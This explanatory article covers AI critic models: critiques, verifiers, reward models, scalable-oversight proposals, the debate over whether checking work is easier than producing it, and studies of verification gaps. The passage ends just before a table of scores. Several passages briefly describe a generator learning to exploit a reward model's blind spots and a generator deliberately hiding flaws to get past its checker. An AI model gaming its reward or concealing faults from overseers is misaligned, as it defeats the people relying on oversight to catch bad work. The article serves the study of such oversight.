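# AI models as critics of their own work, and why critique is hard to train

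## What is an AI critic, and what is it used for?

An AI critic is a model that reads a piece of work, usually produced by an AI model, and writes down what is wrong with it. The work may be a computer program, a proof, a summary or a scientific paper. Most critics today are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the critic is often a copy or close relative of the model whose work it reads. Its comments can guide an immediate correction, help train the model that did the work, or help a person judge how good the work is.

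*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, includes a short example in which ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens a file at a given path but rejects any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function works out the file's full path and uses Python's `startswith()` to check whether that path begins with `/safedir`. This check correctly accepts `/safedir/notes.txt` and rejects `/etc/passwd`, but it also accepts `/safedir_old/salaries.txt`, which is in a different directory whose path begins with the same characters. The function also accepts a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) inside `/safedir` even if the link leads outside it, because the function checks the link's path rather than its destination.

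CriticGPT, which the team had trained to find such errors, quoted the line containing the test and commented that it was insecure. It correctly identified both loopholes and recommended `os.path.commonpath()`, which compares paths directory by directory, or a more robust method. But the suggested function closes only the loophole involving similar names, and a programmer would still have to resolve the links before comparing the paths.

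Here ChatGPT is the *generator*, the model that produces the work, and CriticGPT is the *critic*. The comment is a *critique*, meaning text that names a flaw in words another person or model can check. A *verdict* is a bare judgement such as "insecure" or "3 out of 10", and a model that gives only verdicts is a *discriminator*. A *verifier* is any model or program used to decide whether work is correct, and only some verifiers write critiques. A programmer given only a verdict on the file function would have to search for the fault. The critique points to one line and gives a reason that anybody can test by making a directory called `/safedir_old`. Rewriting the function in response is a *revision*.

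In actor-critic reinforcement learning, an older family of training algorithms, "critic" means something different. That critic outputs a number estimating how much future reward to expect from a given situation, and does not identify flaws.

### The loop

A critic usually works as part of a cycle:

1. The generator produces an answer.
2. The critic reads the task and the answer and writes a critique.
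3. A person, another model or a program checks whether the flaw in the critique is real.
4. If it is, the generator revises the answer, or the user rejects it.
5. The revised answer goes back to the critic, and the cycle repeats until the critic finds nothing more or the budget runs out.

Many systems skip the third step and trust the critic. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) included it in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models on each part of the cycle as a separate task, mostly using short summaries as the work to be critiqued. In their worked example, the model had to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king who does every job himself. The story's last words reveal that he is Steve, a character from the video game Minecraft.

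| Task | What the model receives | What it produces | In the Minecraft example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Question | An answer | The story takes place in a medieval kingdom |
| Verdict | Question, answer | Yes or no: does the answer contain flaws? | Yes |
| Critique | Question, answer | Text naming a flaw | The summary should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Check of the critique | Question, answer, critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? | Yes |
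| Revision | Question, answer, critique | A new answer | The kingdom is now "in the video game Minecraft" |

The revision fixed the problems identified in the critique and little else. The question was only about the setting, but most of the summary described the king and the narrator, and the revision kept all of that. Saunders and colleagues also trained the models to improve an answer without a critique. This gave them a baseline, because a critique contributes nothing if revision works equally well without it.

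For the two yes-or-no tasks they did not simply take the model's word. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they computed a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The critique task always required a critique, even of a perfect answer. The score on the answer could be used to decide whether to ask for a critique, and the score on the critique to decide whether to keep it. Checking a critique this way is now often called *meta-verification*.

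### Precision and recall

A critic can miss a real flaw or report one that does not exist. Papers often call the second error a hallucinated bug; a plainer term is an *invented flaw*. The two errors are measured separately. *Precision* is the share of reported flaws that are real, and *recall* is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. If a program contains five bugs and a critic reports eight, four of them real, the critic's precision is 4/8, or 50%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%.

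Thoroughness and precision tend to conflict. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain invented problems and nitpicks. They compare a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim with one that contains no errors but raises only two minor quibbles. The second has perfect precision but may be nearly useless. For that reason, they had raters score thoroughness, invented problems and overall helpfulness separately.

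Recall is harder to measure than precision. Researchers can compute precision by checking each reported flaw, but recall requires a list of every flaw, reported or not, and most real work has no such list. They partly get around this by putting errors into the work on purpose (*planted errors*) and counting how many the critic finds, or by choosing material with *ground truth*, a trusted answer from an answer key, a test, a proof checker or an expert.

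### Revising answers while the model is in use

The most direct use of a critic is to repeatedly critique and revise a model's answer to a user's problem, then show the user only the final version. This approach has spread quickly in research mathematics. *Turing Agent* (2026), a paper on one such system, describes mathematical agents as increasingly built around repeated proof generation, critique and revision.

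*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system called Rethlas, in which a generation agent writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language and a verification agent reviews it. If the verification agent finds a problem, it returns feedback and the generation agent revises the proof. If it finds none, the loop stops, but the proof is still only a candidate because the verification agent can miss errors. A separate agent called Archon then translates the proof into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Not every system includes this formal step. *Turing Agent* mentions two others, Danus and Ansatz, that accept intermediate claims on a language model's review, and it distinguishes such review from formal proof checking.

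Google DeepMind (2026) built its mathematics agent Aletheia on the same pattern, with a verifier that checks candidate solutions for flaws and sends them back for revision. Aletheia can also report that it has failed to solve a problem. Google DeepMind says this option made researchers more efficient. That is easy to believe, because an agent that must always give an answer will sometimes give a wrong one, which a mathematician then has to read.

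### Supplying a reward for training

Developers can also use a critic to train the generator. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and developers then train it further. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they give it examples of good answers to imitate. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

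Where ground truth exists, a program can hand out the reward, for instance by comparing the solution of a mathematics problem with the answer key. For a summary or a piece of advice there is no key. The usual substitute is a *reward model*, a model that learns from people's choices to predict how good an answer is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, sets out the standard recipe. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and training fits those numbers so that they predict the choices:

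P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being the one a person prefers. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no person has read. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

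A standard reward model is a discriminator, meaning that it outputs a score without reasons. Developers can instead prompt a language model to compare two answers, briefly explain its view and then give a verdict, which replaces the human choice. Lambert notes that these judges still tend to do worse than standard reward models on tests of reward models. However, people can inspect the judges' explanations.

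A critic's mistake does more harm when the critic supplies the reward for training than in a single revision, where it spoils only one answer, because the generator learns to exploit a consistent blind spot in the source of its reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new player against it. The player's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual score in the game collapsed.

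Scores are also useful without any training. In *best-of-N* sampling, the generator writes N answers to the same question and the user receives the one that a judge scores highest. Lambert writes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques. Best-of-N is simple because it needs only verdicts, but it can only choose among the answers already written. If all N answers contain the `startswith()` mistake, the chosen answer does too, whereas a critique could have identified what to change. A related method, rejection sampling, fine-tunes the generator on the highest-scoring answers, commonly after drawing 10 to 30 or more for each question.

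### Helping a person judge

RLHF relies on people to compare a model's answers, and people make mistakes. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its remaining errors became subtler and harder for raters to spot. For example, a rater who tries the file-access function on two or three ordinary paths will see it behave correctly and may well mark it as good. The reward model then learns to score similar code highly.

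A critic's comments can go to a human rater, who makes the final decision. In one arrangement that McAleese and colleagues tried, contractors opened a review that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own, and they deleted many. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk that covers the same project, explains that a bug may be very hard to find, but a person should have a much easier time confirming it once the critic has pointed it out. Invented flaws can do harm here too, because raters sometimes believe them.

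In self-correction, a critique is meant to improve the model's answer. The same critique could instead be used to help a person judge that answer better. In that case, the model's answers improve only later, if training on the better judgements improves the model.

### Where the idea comes from

The older motive for using AI critics is to help human judges, and it comes from research on AI safety. If people can no longer tell good output from bad, training on their feedback rewards whatever looks good to them. Research on this problem is called *scalable oversight*, and three proposals in 2018 used AI to help the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, May 2018) began with a system that gives answers and also points out flaws in answers. Those alleged flaws might be mistaken too, so something must point out flaws in them, and repeating this step leads to a debate between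 two models before a human judge. In the paper's example, one debater proposes a holiday in Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers this critique by saying that an expedited service takes only two weeks. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, October 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the model answer those, the person combines the results, and the model trains on the combined answer. In November, Leike and colleagues described *recursive reward modelling*, in which each trained model helps the user evaluate the next. For example, someone training a model to write fantasy novels cannot read every draft closely, so helper models would summarise the plot, check the grammar and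 assess the prose.

None of the three had been tested much in practice at the time. The debate paper reported one small experiment with images of handwritten digits, and the amplification paper used five toy problems with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. Saunders and colleagues chose written critiques as a simple form of such help that they could build with the language models of 2022. OpenAI's announcement of that work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), gives the same reason as the earlier proposals, that models may learn to produce output that looks good but contains errors people systematically miss. McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and they did not know when a further step would be worth adding. The whole programme assumes, as Leike and colleagues stated, that for many tasks it is easier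 to evaluate a result than to produce it.

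## Is judging work easier than producing it?

The best-known argument that judging is easier comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much work it takes to solve a problem. A Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve, but anybody can check a finished grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), which is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. But a computer can check a proposed group by looking up whether each of its 44,850 pairs are friends.

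Complexity theorists call an algorithm fast if its number of steps on an input of size n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, called a certificate, that a fast algorithm can check. In the Facebook problem, the question is whether such a group exists, and the list of names is the certificate. The definition of NP doesn't require short proofs for "no" answers, so if Facebook has no such group, there may be no short way to show it.

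Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem quickly can ignore the certificate and work out the answer alone. Nobody has proved whether P and NP are the same. Most computer scientists believe they differ, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). If they do, some problems are harder to solve than to check. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they differ at 96%.

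### A small example

The standard NP problem is *3-SAT*. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, and each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable (an *assignment*) makes every clause true. This formula has four variables and five clauses:

1. a or b or c
2. not-a or not-b or d
3. not-a or c or not-d
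4. a or not-c or d
5. not-b or not-c or not-d

Suppose a generator proposes that a and b are true and c and d are false, and a critic answers that clause 2 fails. Clause 2 is true only if a is false, b is false or d is true, and none of these holds. A reader can check this quickly, without looking at the other clauses or knowing how the generator reached its proposal.

The critique proves that the assignment is wrong but doesn't show how to fix it. Making d true fixes clause 2 but breaks clause 3. Making b false instead solves the problem, because all five clauses are then true.

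A formula with four variables has only 16 possible assignments, so a person could try them all. With a hundred variables there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰, but checking any one of them still means reading each clause only once. Researchers long assumed that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially, with each added variable multiplying it by some fixed factor. OpenAI refuted this assumption in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The algorithm is still too slow to put 3-SAT in P, and it changes nothing in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to trying every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

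### One flaw or every flaw

In 3-SAT, a critic can show that an assignment is wrong by finding one false clause, while a checker has to go through every clause to show that it is right. Both jobs are quick because the list of clauses covers everything that could be wrong with an assignment, but most work comes with no such list.

Someone could also claim that no assignment satisfies the same formula. A single satisfying assignment would refute this claim, and a reader could check that assignment in seconds, but finding it means solving the 3-SAT problem. If the claim is true, someone has to rule out every assignment, and nobody knows a form of certificate for this that is always short. Checking a critique, finding a flaw and certifying that the work is sound are therefore separate tasks that can differ enormously in difficulty.

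| Work to be judged | Checking a reported flaw | Finding a flaw | Certifying that there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assignment for a 3-SAT formula | Read one clause | Read clauses until one fails | Read every clause |
| The claim that a formula has no solution | Test one assignment | Search the possible assignments | Rule out every assignment |
| A program that should be secure | Try the reported attack | Search for an attack that works | Rule out every attack |
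| An essay that should be accurate | Look up one statement | Look up statements until one proves false | Look up every statement |

People who say that evaluation is easier than generation are often thinking only of confirming a flaw that someone has already pointed out. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike illustrates the general principle with a bug that is easier to confirm than to find. But judging a program involves both finding bugs and confirming them, so the example doesn't show whether finding the bug is easier than writing the program, or whether a program with no reported bugs is safe to use.

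A loop of critique and revision can stop too early. Each round may remove a real flaw, and each removal may be easy to confirm, but the final version may still contain the worst flaw because the critic never noticed it.

### Wentworth's counterexample

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objects to drawing any general lesson from P and NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some problems with easy checks are hard to solve, but nothing follows about problems that have no easy check.

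His counterexample uses programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop instead of running forever. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints one word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. So producing a program that halts is easier than judging whether an arbitrary program does.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate and amplification proposals, replied in the comments that a buyer can refuse the cases that are hard to judge. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall may be unable to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who wants a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. The customer can send it back and ask for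 a program that obviously halts.

A generator can also supply evidence along with its work. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but there is no known fast way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. Even for 10,403, this takes a while by hand, but it takes seconds once the generator adds that 10,403 is 101 × 103. Many websites apply a similar idea to users' posts. Harmful code is hard to recognise in raw HTML, the code behind web pages, so these sites accept only a much simpler format in which users can do little damage.

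Formal proofs work this way too, although they are easy for a computer to check and not necessarily for a person. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results on a single day in October. Some came with proofs in Lean, so a computer could check them at once, but hardly any human had understood any of the proofs. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the problems and compared the written proof to the work of someone on psychedelics. How hard a proof is to check depends on its form and on who is checking.

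### Work that hides its faults

Wentworth replied to Christiano that rejecting doubtful cases only works against an honest generator. A generator that aims to get past the checker will look for flawed work that seems obviously fine. The checker must then be right about everything the generator might submit, because a single mistake is enough to let bad work through. He thinks everyday experience makes checking seem easier than it is, because people mostly delegate tasks whose results they can check. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, he argues, only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence.

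Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either. He thinks that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a fault, and that security is hard mainly because the attacker can choose where to hide one. The defender has to search the whole program, but a critic can do that searching, and a correct claim that a particular vulnerability exists is usually easy to verify. As a counterexample, he asked for a piece of software with a vulnerability that people would struggle to recognise even after someone had pointed it out. He had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

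Wentworth doubted that this absence of counterexamples meant much. He argued that if such vulnerabilities were common, people would mostly fail to notice them and would struggle to verify one even when shown it. He pointed to juries, whose unreliability suggested to him that an ordinary person often cannot follow a correct objection to a lawyer's argument. Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees, so one can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise. In software, someone who finds a vulnerability can also prove it by attacking the system, even if nobody can follow their reasoning.

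Christiano has the stronger argument on software, because a working attack convinces people who could never have found it. His argument is weaker for work that nobody can test this way. Wentworth gives the example of a claim in a biology paper that a certain protein mediates inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for invented data or suspicious statistics, but cannot establish from the paper alone whether the claim is true. He also imagines a product that works only if 100 workers all do their parts correctly. Even after the product fails, a worker who made one small component cannot tell whether that component caused the failure.

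In some of Wentworth's examples, the person judging lacks a clear standard as well as information. Someone buying a refrigerator may want the one that is best by their own long-term values, but could not write down a test for that. More computing power would not help the buyer, whereas in 3-SAT everybody agrees what a solution is and the difficulty is finding one. Outsourced code is an intermediate case. Software tools could in principle prove that a contractor's large C program does what the customer wants, but the customer would first have to state exactly what that is in a formal language. Wentworth expects this to take at least as much work as writing the code.

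In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth extends the argument to ordinary shopping. His best guess is that Christiano believes checking is generally easy, and that this belief explains much of their disagreement about handing work to AI. Wentworth expects the keyboard, chair and refrigerator in his own house to have faults that he never knew to look for. He has often had a sore neck from sitting at a desk and only later realised that the screen was at an awkward angle. He had adjusted his neck without noticing, and the pain came hours afterwards. A buyer who sits in a chair for a minute learns that it holds a person and feels comfortable, but wouldn't discover a problem like this that takes hours to appear.

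Several readers replied that this shows only that checking is imperfect, not that it is as hard as producing. Most people can tell that a bottle holds water but have no idea how to make one, and a buyer who overlooks half the faults of a chair may still be far better at judging chairs than at building them. The reply is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem of training a model on such judgements. A manufacturer has little reason to fix a fault that no buyer notices, and rewarding a generator for satisfying an imperfect judge does not train it to fix the faults the judge misses. For training, it therefore matters which faults the judge misses, even if judging the work is much easier than producing it. A version of the same dispute, with much higher stakes, concerns whether people and models can judge research on AI safety.

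### What makes a task easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei describes how the difficulty of checking work, compared with producing it, depends on the task. Checking a Sudoku is much easier than solving it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Some work is harder to check than to produce. Checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it, and anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

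How easy it is to check work depends on what the checker wants to know. Wei writes that a team of engineers needs years to build a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that photos load and comments appear, but can't easily tell whether the site leaks private messages, and the engineers may not know either.

Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. With an answer key, anyone can check the final answer to a competition problem, and a good set of tests can replace a tedious reading of a program. If the task is to name a Dutch football player, a list of famous ones settles many answers, but somebody still has to look up the rest. Part of the work of checking shifts to whoever wrote the key, the tests or the list, and the check is only as reliable as what they wrote. A correct number reached by faulty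 reasoning still matches an answer key, and tests can miss a fault like the one in ChatGPT's file-access function.

From these cases he draws what he calls verifier's law, which holds that a task becomes easier to train AI on in proportion to how well its solutions can be checked. He lists five conditions:

- *Objective truth*: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- *Speed*: a checker can verify a solution in a few seconds.
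- *Scale*: a checker can verify many solutions at the same time.
- *Low noise*: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- *Continuous reward*: the check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond marking them right or wrong.

Wei's example of a task that meets all five conditions is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. A program can measure any proposed arrangement and immediately check whether it beats the record. The diet fails on speed, and also on noise because health depends on much besides what people eat. "Law" is a strong word for a generalisation from the recent history of AI, and Wei does not measure the proportion. The conditions are still useful because they separate several things that "easy to check" can mean. A person can approve an essay in seconds, for instance, but that approval may be weak evidence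 that the essay is true.

### A check that exists and a model that can do it

None of these arguments shows that judging is easier in general. But when a question has a single correct answer, checking cannot be much harder than solving, because anyone who can solve it can solve it again and compare answers. This indicates whether the answer is right, but not necessarily where a mistake occurred. It also does little to catch errors when the generator and critic are copies of one model that tends to make the same error twice.

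The P and NP argument also concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and many real cases are easier. If P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal proof. Nobody has shown that P equals NP, but AI models now find proofs of important theorems, as Fortnow observes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). A model can become very good at producing work even in a field where producing it is much harder than checking it in the worst case.

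A fast check does not guarantee a competent critic either. A few lines of ordinary code can test the five clauses above without error. A language model reading the same clauses relies on what it learned in training, and it may misread a negation or report that a true clause fails. Complexity theory can establish that a fast checking procedure exists, but not that a model has learned to follow it. To find that out, researchers have to measure how well the same model produces answers, recognises bad ones and explains what is wrong with them.

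## How far does critique lag behind generation and recognition?

The three abilities are hard to compare because each has its own kind of score. If a model gets 60% of its answers and 70% of its verdicts right and finds 50% of the flaws, the numbers do not show which ability is ahead, partly because a coin toss would get half of the verdicts right. Saunders and colleagues measured all three abilities in the same unit, the quality of the answer the user would end up with. They also trained one model on all the tasks together, so a gap between its scores could not come from using a weaker model for one of them.

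### Three abilities on one scale

The method relies on best-of-N sampling with two answers to each question.

- *G*, for generation, is the average quality of a single answer, with no picking.
- *D*, for discrimination, is the average quality of the answers that the model's own discriminator picks.
- *C*, for critique, is the average quality of the answers that win on their critiques. The model writes a critique of each answer, and a person checks whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. The answer with the less severe flaw wins, and a critique that the person rejects counts as no flaw at all.

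Because both answers are to the same question, a discriminator gets no credit for merely noticing that a question is difficult. The differences between the scores are the gaps:

| Gap | Calculation | What a positive gap means |
|---|---|---|
| Generation-discrimination gap | D − G | The model can recognise the better of its own answers |
| Generation-critique gap | C − G | A person can pick better answers by checking the model's critiques |
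| Discrimination-critique gap | D − C | The model's verdicts separate good answers from bad ones better than its critiques do |

The first of these is one way to measure what most papers call the *generation-verification gap*.

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and its discriminator always distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Suppose also that its critic identifies the flaw in half of the wrong answers and never faults a right one.

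| The two answers | How often this happens | Discriminator picks a right answer | Critic leads to a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 36% | Always | Always |
| One right, one wrong | 48% | Always | 75% of the time |
| Both wrong | 16% | Never | Never |
| All pairs | 100% | 84% | 72% |

With critiques, the right answer is chosen in 75% of the mixed pairs. In half of these pairs, the critic names the flaw and the right answer is chosen. In the other half, it finds no fault with either answer, so the choice is random and is right half the time. Critique accuracy (C) is therefore 72%, compared with 60% for generation (G) and 84% for discrimination (D), which makes the discrimination-critique gap 12 points.

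The gap depends on the generator as well as the critic. If the generator is right 95% of the time, the same discriminator and critic reach about 99.8% and 97.4%, and the gap falls to 2.4 points even though the critic still misses half of the flaws. So if the gap shrinks as models grow, it may be only because their answers have improved.

### What the 2022 models could do

Saunders and colleagues took these measurements on five models of different capability. People judged the answers and critiques for summaries, and a program judged them without error for four artificial tasks. For 3-SAT, a critique had to name a false clause. For adding two six-digit numbers, it had to name a wrong digit and give the right one. For RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, it had to name a wrongly answered question and give the right answer. The fourth task was putting words in alphabetical order.

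Discrimination and critique scores were both higher than generation scores almost everywhere, except where a model could not do the task at all. The gap between discrimination and critique was less consistent. Discrimination was ahead for summaries and 3-SAT, but critique was ahead for addition and RACE. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. For most of the artificial tasks it may have narrowed as the models improved, while for RACE the trend went the other way. The team concluded that the gap depends on the task and that nobody could yet say whether training would close it in general.

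The summary result suggested that the models' verdicts drew on information that never appeared in their critiques. This might have been bad luck, since the model wrote only one critique of each answer. So Saunders and colleagues had the model write eight critiques and show the person the one it scored as most helpful. This improved the choice of answers, and letting the person read all eight improved it further, but both methods still seemed to fall short of the discriminator.

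"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" raises several doubts about what the gap between recognition and critique measures. One is that the discriminator for summaries may have picked up on style. The contractors who wrote the training examples differed in how they wrote and in how many flaws they left, so the discriminator could mark down an answer because it resembled a careless contractor's work. That verdict would often be correct, but the discriminator would not have found a specific flaw that a critique could describe. People can likewise tell a cat from a dog at a glance without being able to explain how. It may therefore be impossible to close part of the gap by training a better critic.

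Having a person check the critiques distorts the measurement in the opposite direction. Suppose the critic in the example above also invents a flaw in half of the right answers. C remains 72%, because the person rejects every invented flaw. Without that check, the critic would fault right and wrong answers equally often, so its critiques wouldn't help tell them apart and the result would fall back to 60%. The critic can therefore guess at flaws and rely on the person to reject the wrong guesses, while the discriminator gets no such help. Saunders and colleagues suspected that this explained the negative gaps for addition and RACE. They expected the advantage to fade in larger models, which should learn to judge critiques about as well as people do.

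The human judgments used as ground truth for summaries were also weak, since people missed flaws that they found when shown the model's critiques. The models had learned only from examples, without reinforcement learning. The results are best read as evidence that a discrimination-critique gap can exist, and its size in 2022 is a poor guide to its size in current models.

### Recognition against generation in newer models

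Much of the later work compares how well models judge answers with how well they produce them, leaving critiques aside. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, a 2026 paper on testing models whose work people can no longer follow, reports that recognition is far ahead of generation. It used GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting as a stand-in for ground truth. By that standard, eight other models answered between 16% and 99% of questions correctly, while their verdicts when critiquing answers matched GPT-5.4's 88% to 96% of the time. The weakest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, got 15.7% of its answers right and agreed on 95.3% of critiques. Agreement is a generous measure, though, because a model that always gives the same verdict can score highly if nearly all the answers deserve that verdict.

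Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, avoided this problem by measuring separately how often a verifier accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. They had GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters answer questions from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and then judge one another's answers. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but they scored only the verdict.

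Problem difficulty mostly affected how verifiers judged right answers, which they accepted less often as problems got harder. The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a verifier that reached a wrong solution would reject a right one. This kind of mistake appeared in 39.1% of GPT-4o's rejections of right answers to hard problems. On hard multiple-choice questions, it can make a verifier do worse than chance. With three options, a verifier that always settles on a wrong one rejects every right answer and accepts about half of the wrong answers, because they match its own. Its accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, is about 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

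The generator's strength mostly affected how well verifiers caught wrong answers. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic mistakes or never reached an answer. Strong ones more often made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. Two models that reason at length before giving a verdict also had more trouble catching errors from stronger generators, although they detected errors better on easy problems than on hard ones. A critic that reviews a good generator's work therefore has to find errors that are harder to detect.

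The verifier's problem-solving ability helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where its correlation with verdict accuracy was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, verification accuracy levelled off at around 65%, even for more capable verifiers. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly everything, but their accuracy as verifiers differed by about ten points. Being able to solve a problem was evidently not enough for a model to spot a subtle mistake in a solution it hadn't written.

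### Facts

A verifier can work through a mathematics problem, but it cannot derive a plain fact, which the model either learned in training or did not. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) treats this as a different kind of gap from the computational gap, which resembles P versus NP, and the aesthetic gap between recognising fine prose and writing it.

One study used 150 invented facts to control what the models had seen, for instance that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. It trained eight open models on ten wordings of each fact and tested them throughout training. The models could judge whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure themselves. This gap usually closed with more training, but not for one small model, Phi-4 Mini. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce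 the old ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined slowly and then held steady.

The models' recognition didn't fully update when they were trained on a new version of a fact. They gave the new answer when asked, but still confirmed the old one too. A critic with this fault would approve an outdated statement that the same model would no longer write.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in large commercial models when they asked about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort produced the correct score 50% of the time. It accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time, for an average of 84%, which is 34 points above the 50% expected from guessing. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully change how often it produced the correct score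 or its overall accuracy in verifying scores.

For such facts, a useful critique may be much harder to write than a verdict. Writing "the score is wrong" adds nothing to a rejection. A reader would want the right score, and to supply it the model has to generate the answer, which GPT-5.4 fails to do half the time. So a model can be much better at recognising factual errors than at correcting them.

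### An early report of the opposite pattern

West, Lu and colleagues proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) that models learn to produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand it. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people on 13 language datasets, both on writing a response and on picking the right one from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing responses but worse at picking them.

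GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases. GPT-4 also misread a story it had written. In the story, three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, but GPT-4 answered that they had sketched only one design.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because West and colleagues measured models against people. A model can be worse than people at picking answers and still be better at picking answers than at writing them. They also built the subtle alternatives to be misleading, so the 19% does not describe how GPT-4 would judge ordinary summaries. Still, the finding fits Zhou and colleagues' later observation that recognition weakens sharply when errors are not obvious.

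### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Proof checking has a modern counterpart to the discrimination-critique gap, because experts can score a model's verdict and its reasons separately. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tested 11 models on both writing and checking university-level proofs. The writing test had 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. The checking test had 888 model-written proofs. Experts with doctoral-level training had read each proof to the end and recorded the first error that broke the argument, apart from any smaller slips that an author could easily fix.

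A model checking a proof had to give a verdict and explain it. Kong and colleagues scored the verdict alone, and then scored it again with the requirement that the explanation and the location of the error agree with the experts'. Another model did this second comparison, and it matched human assessments 96.7% of the time. These are the scores, in per cent, for five of the models:

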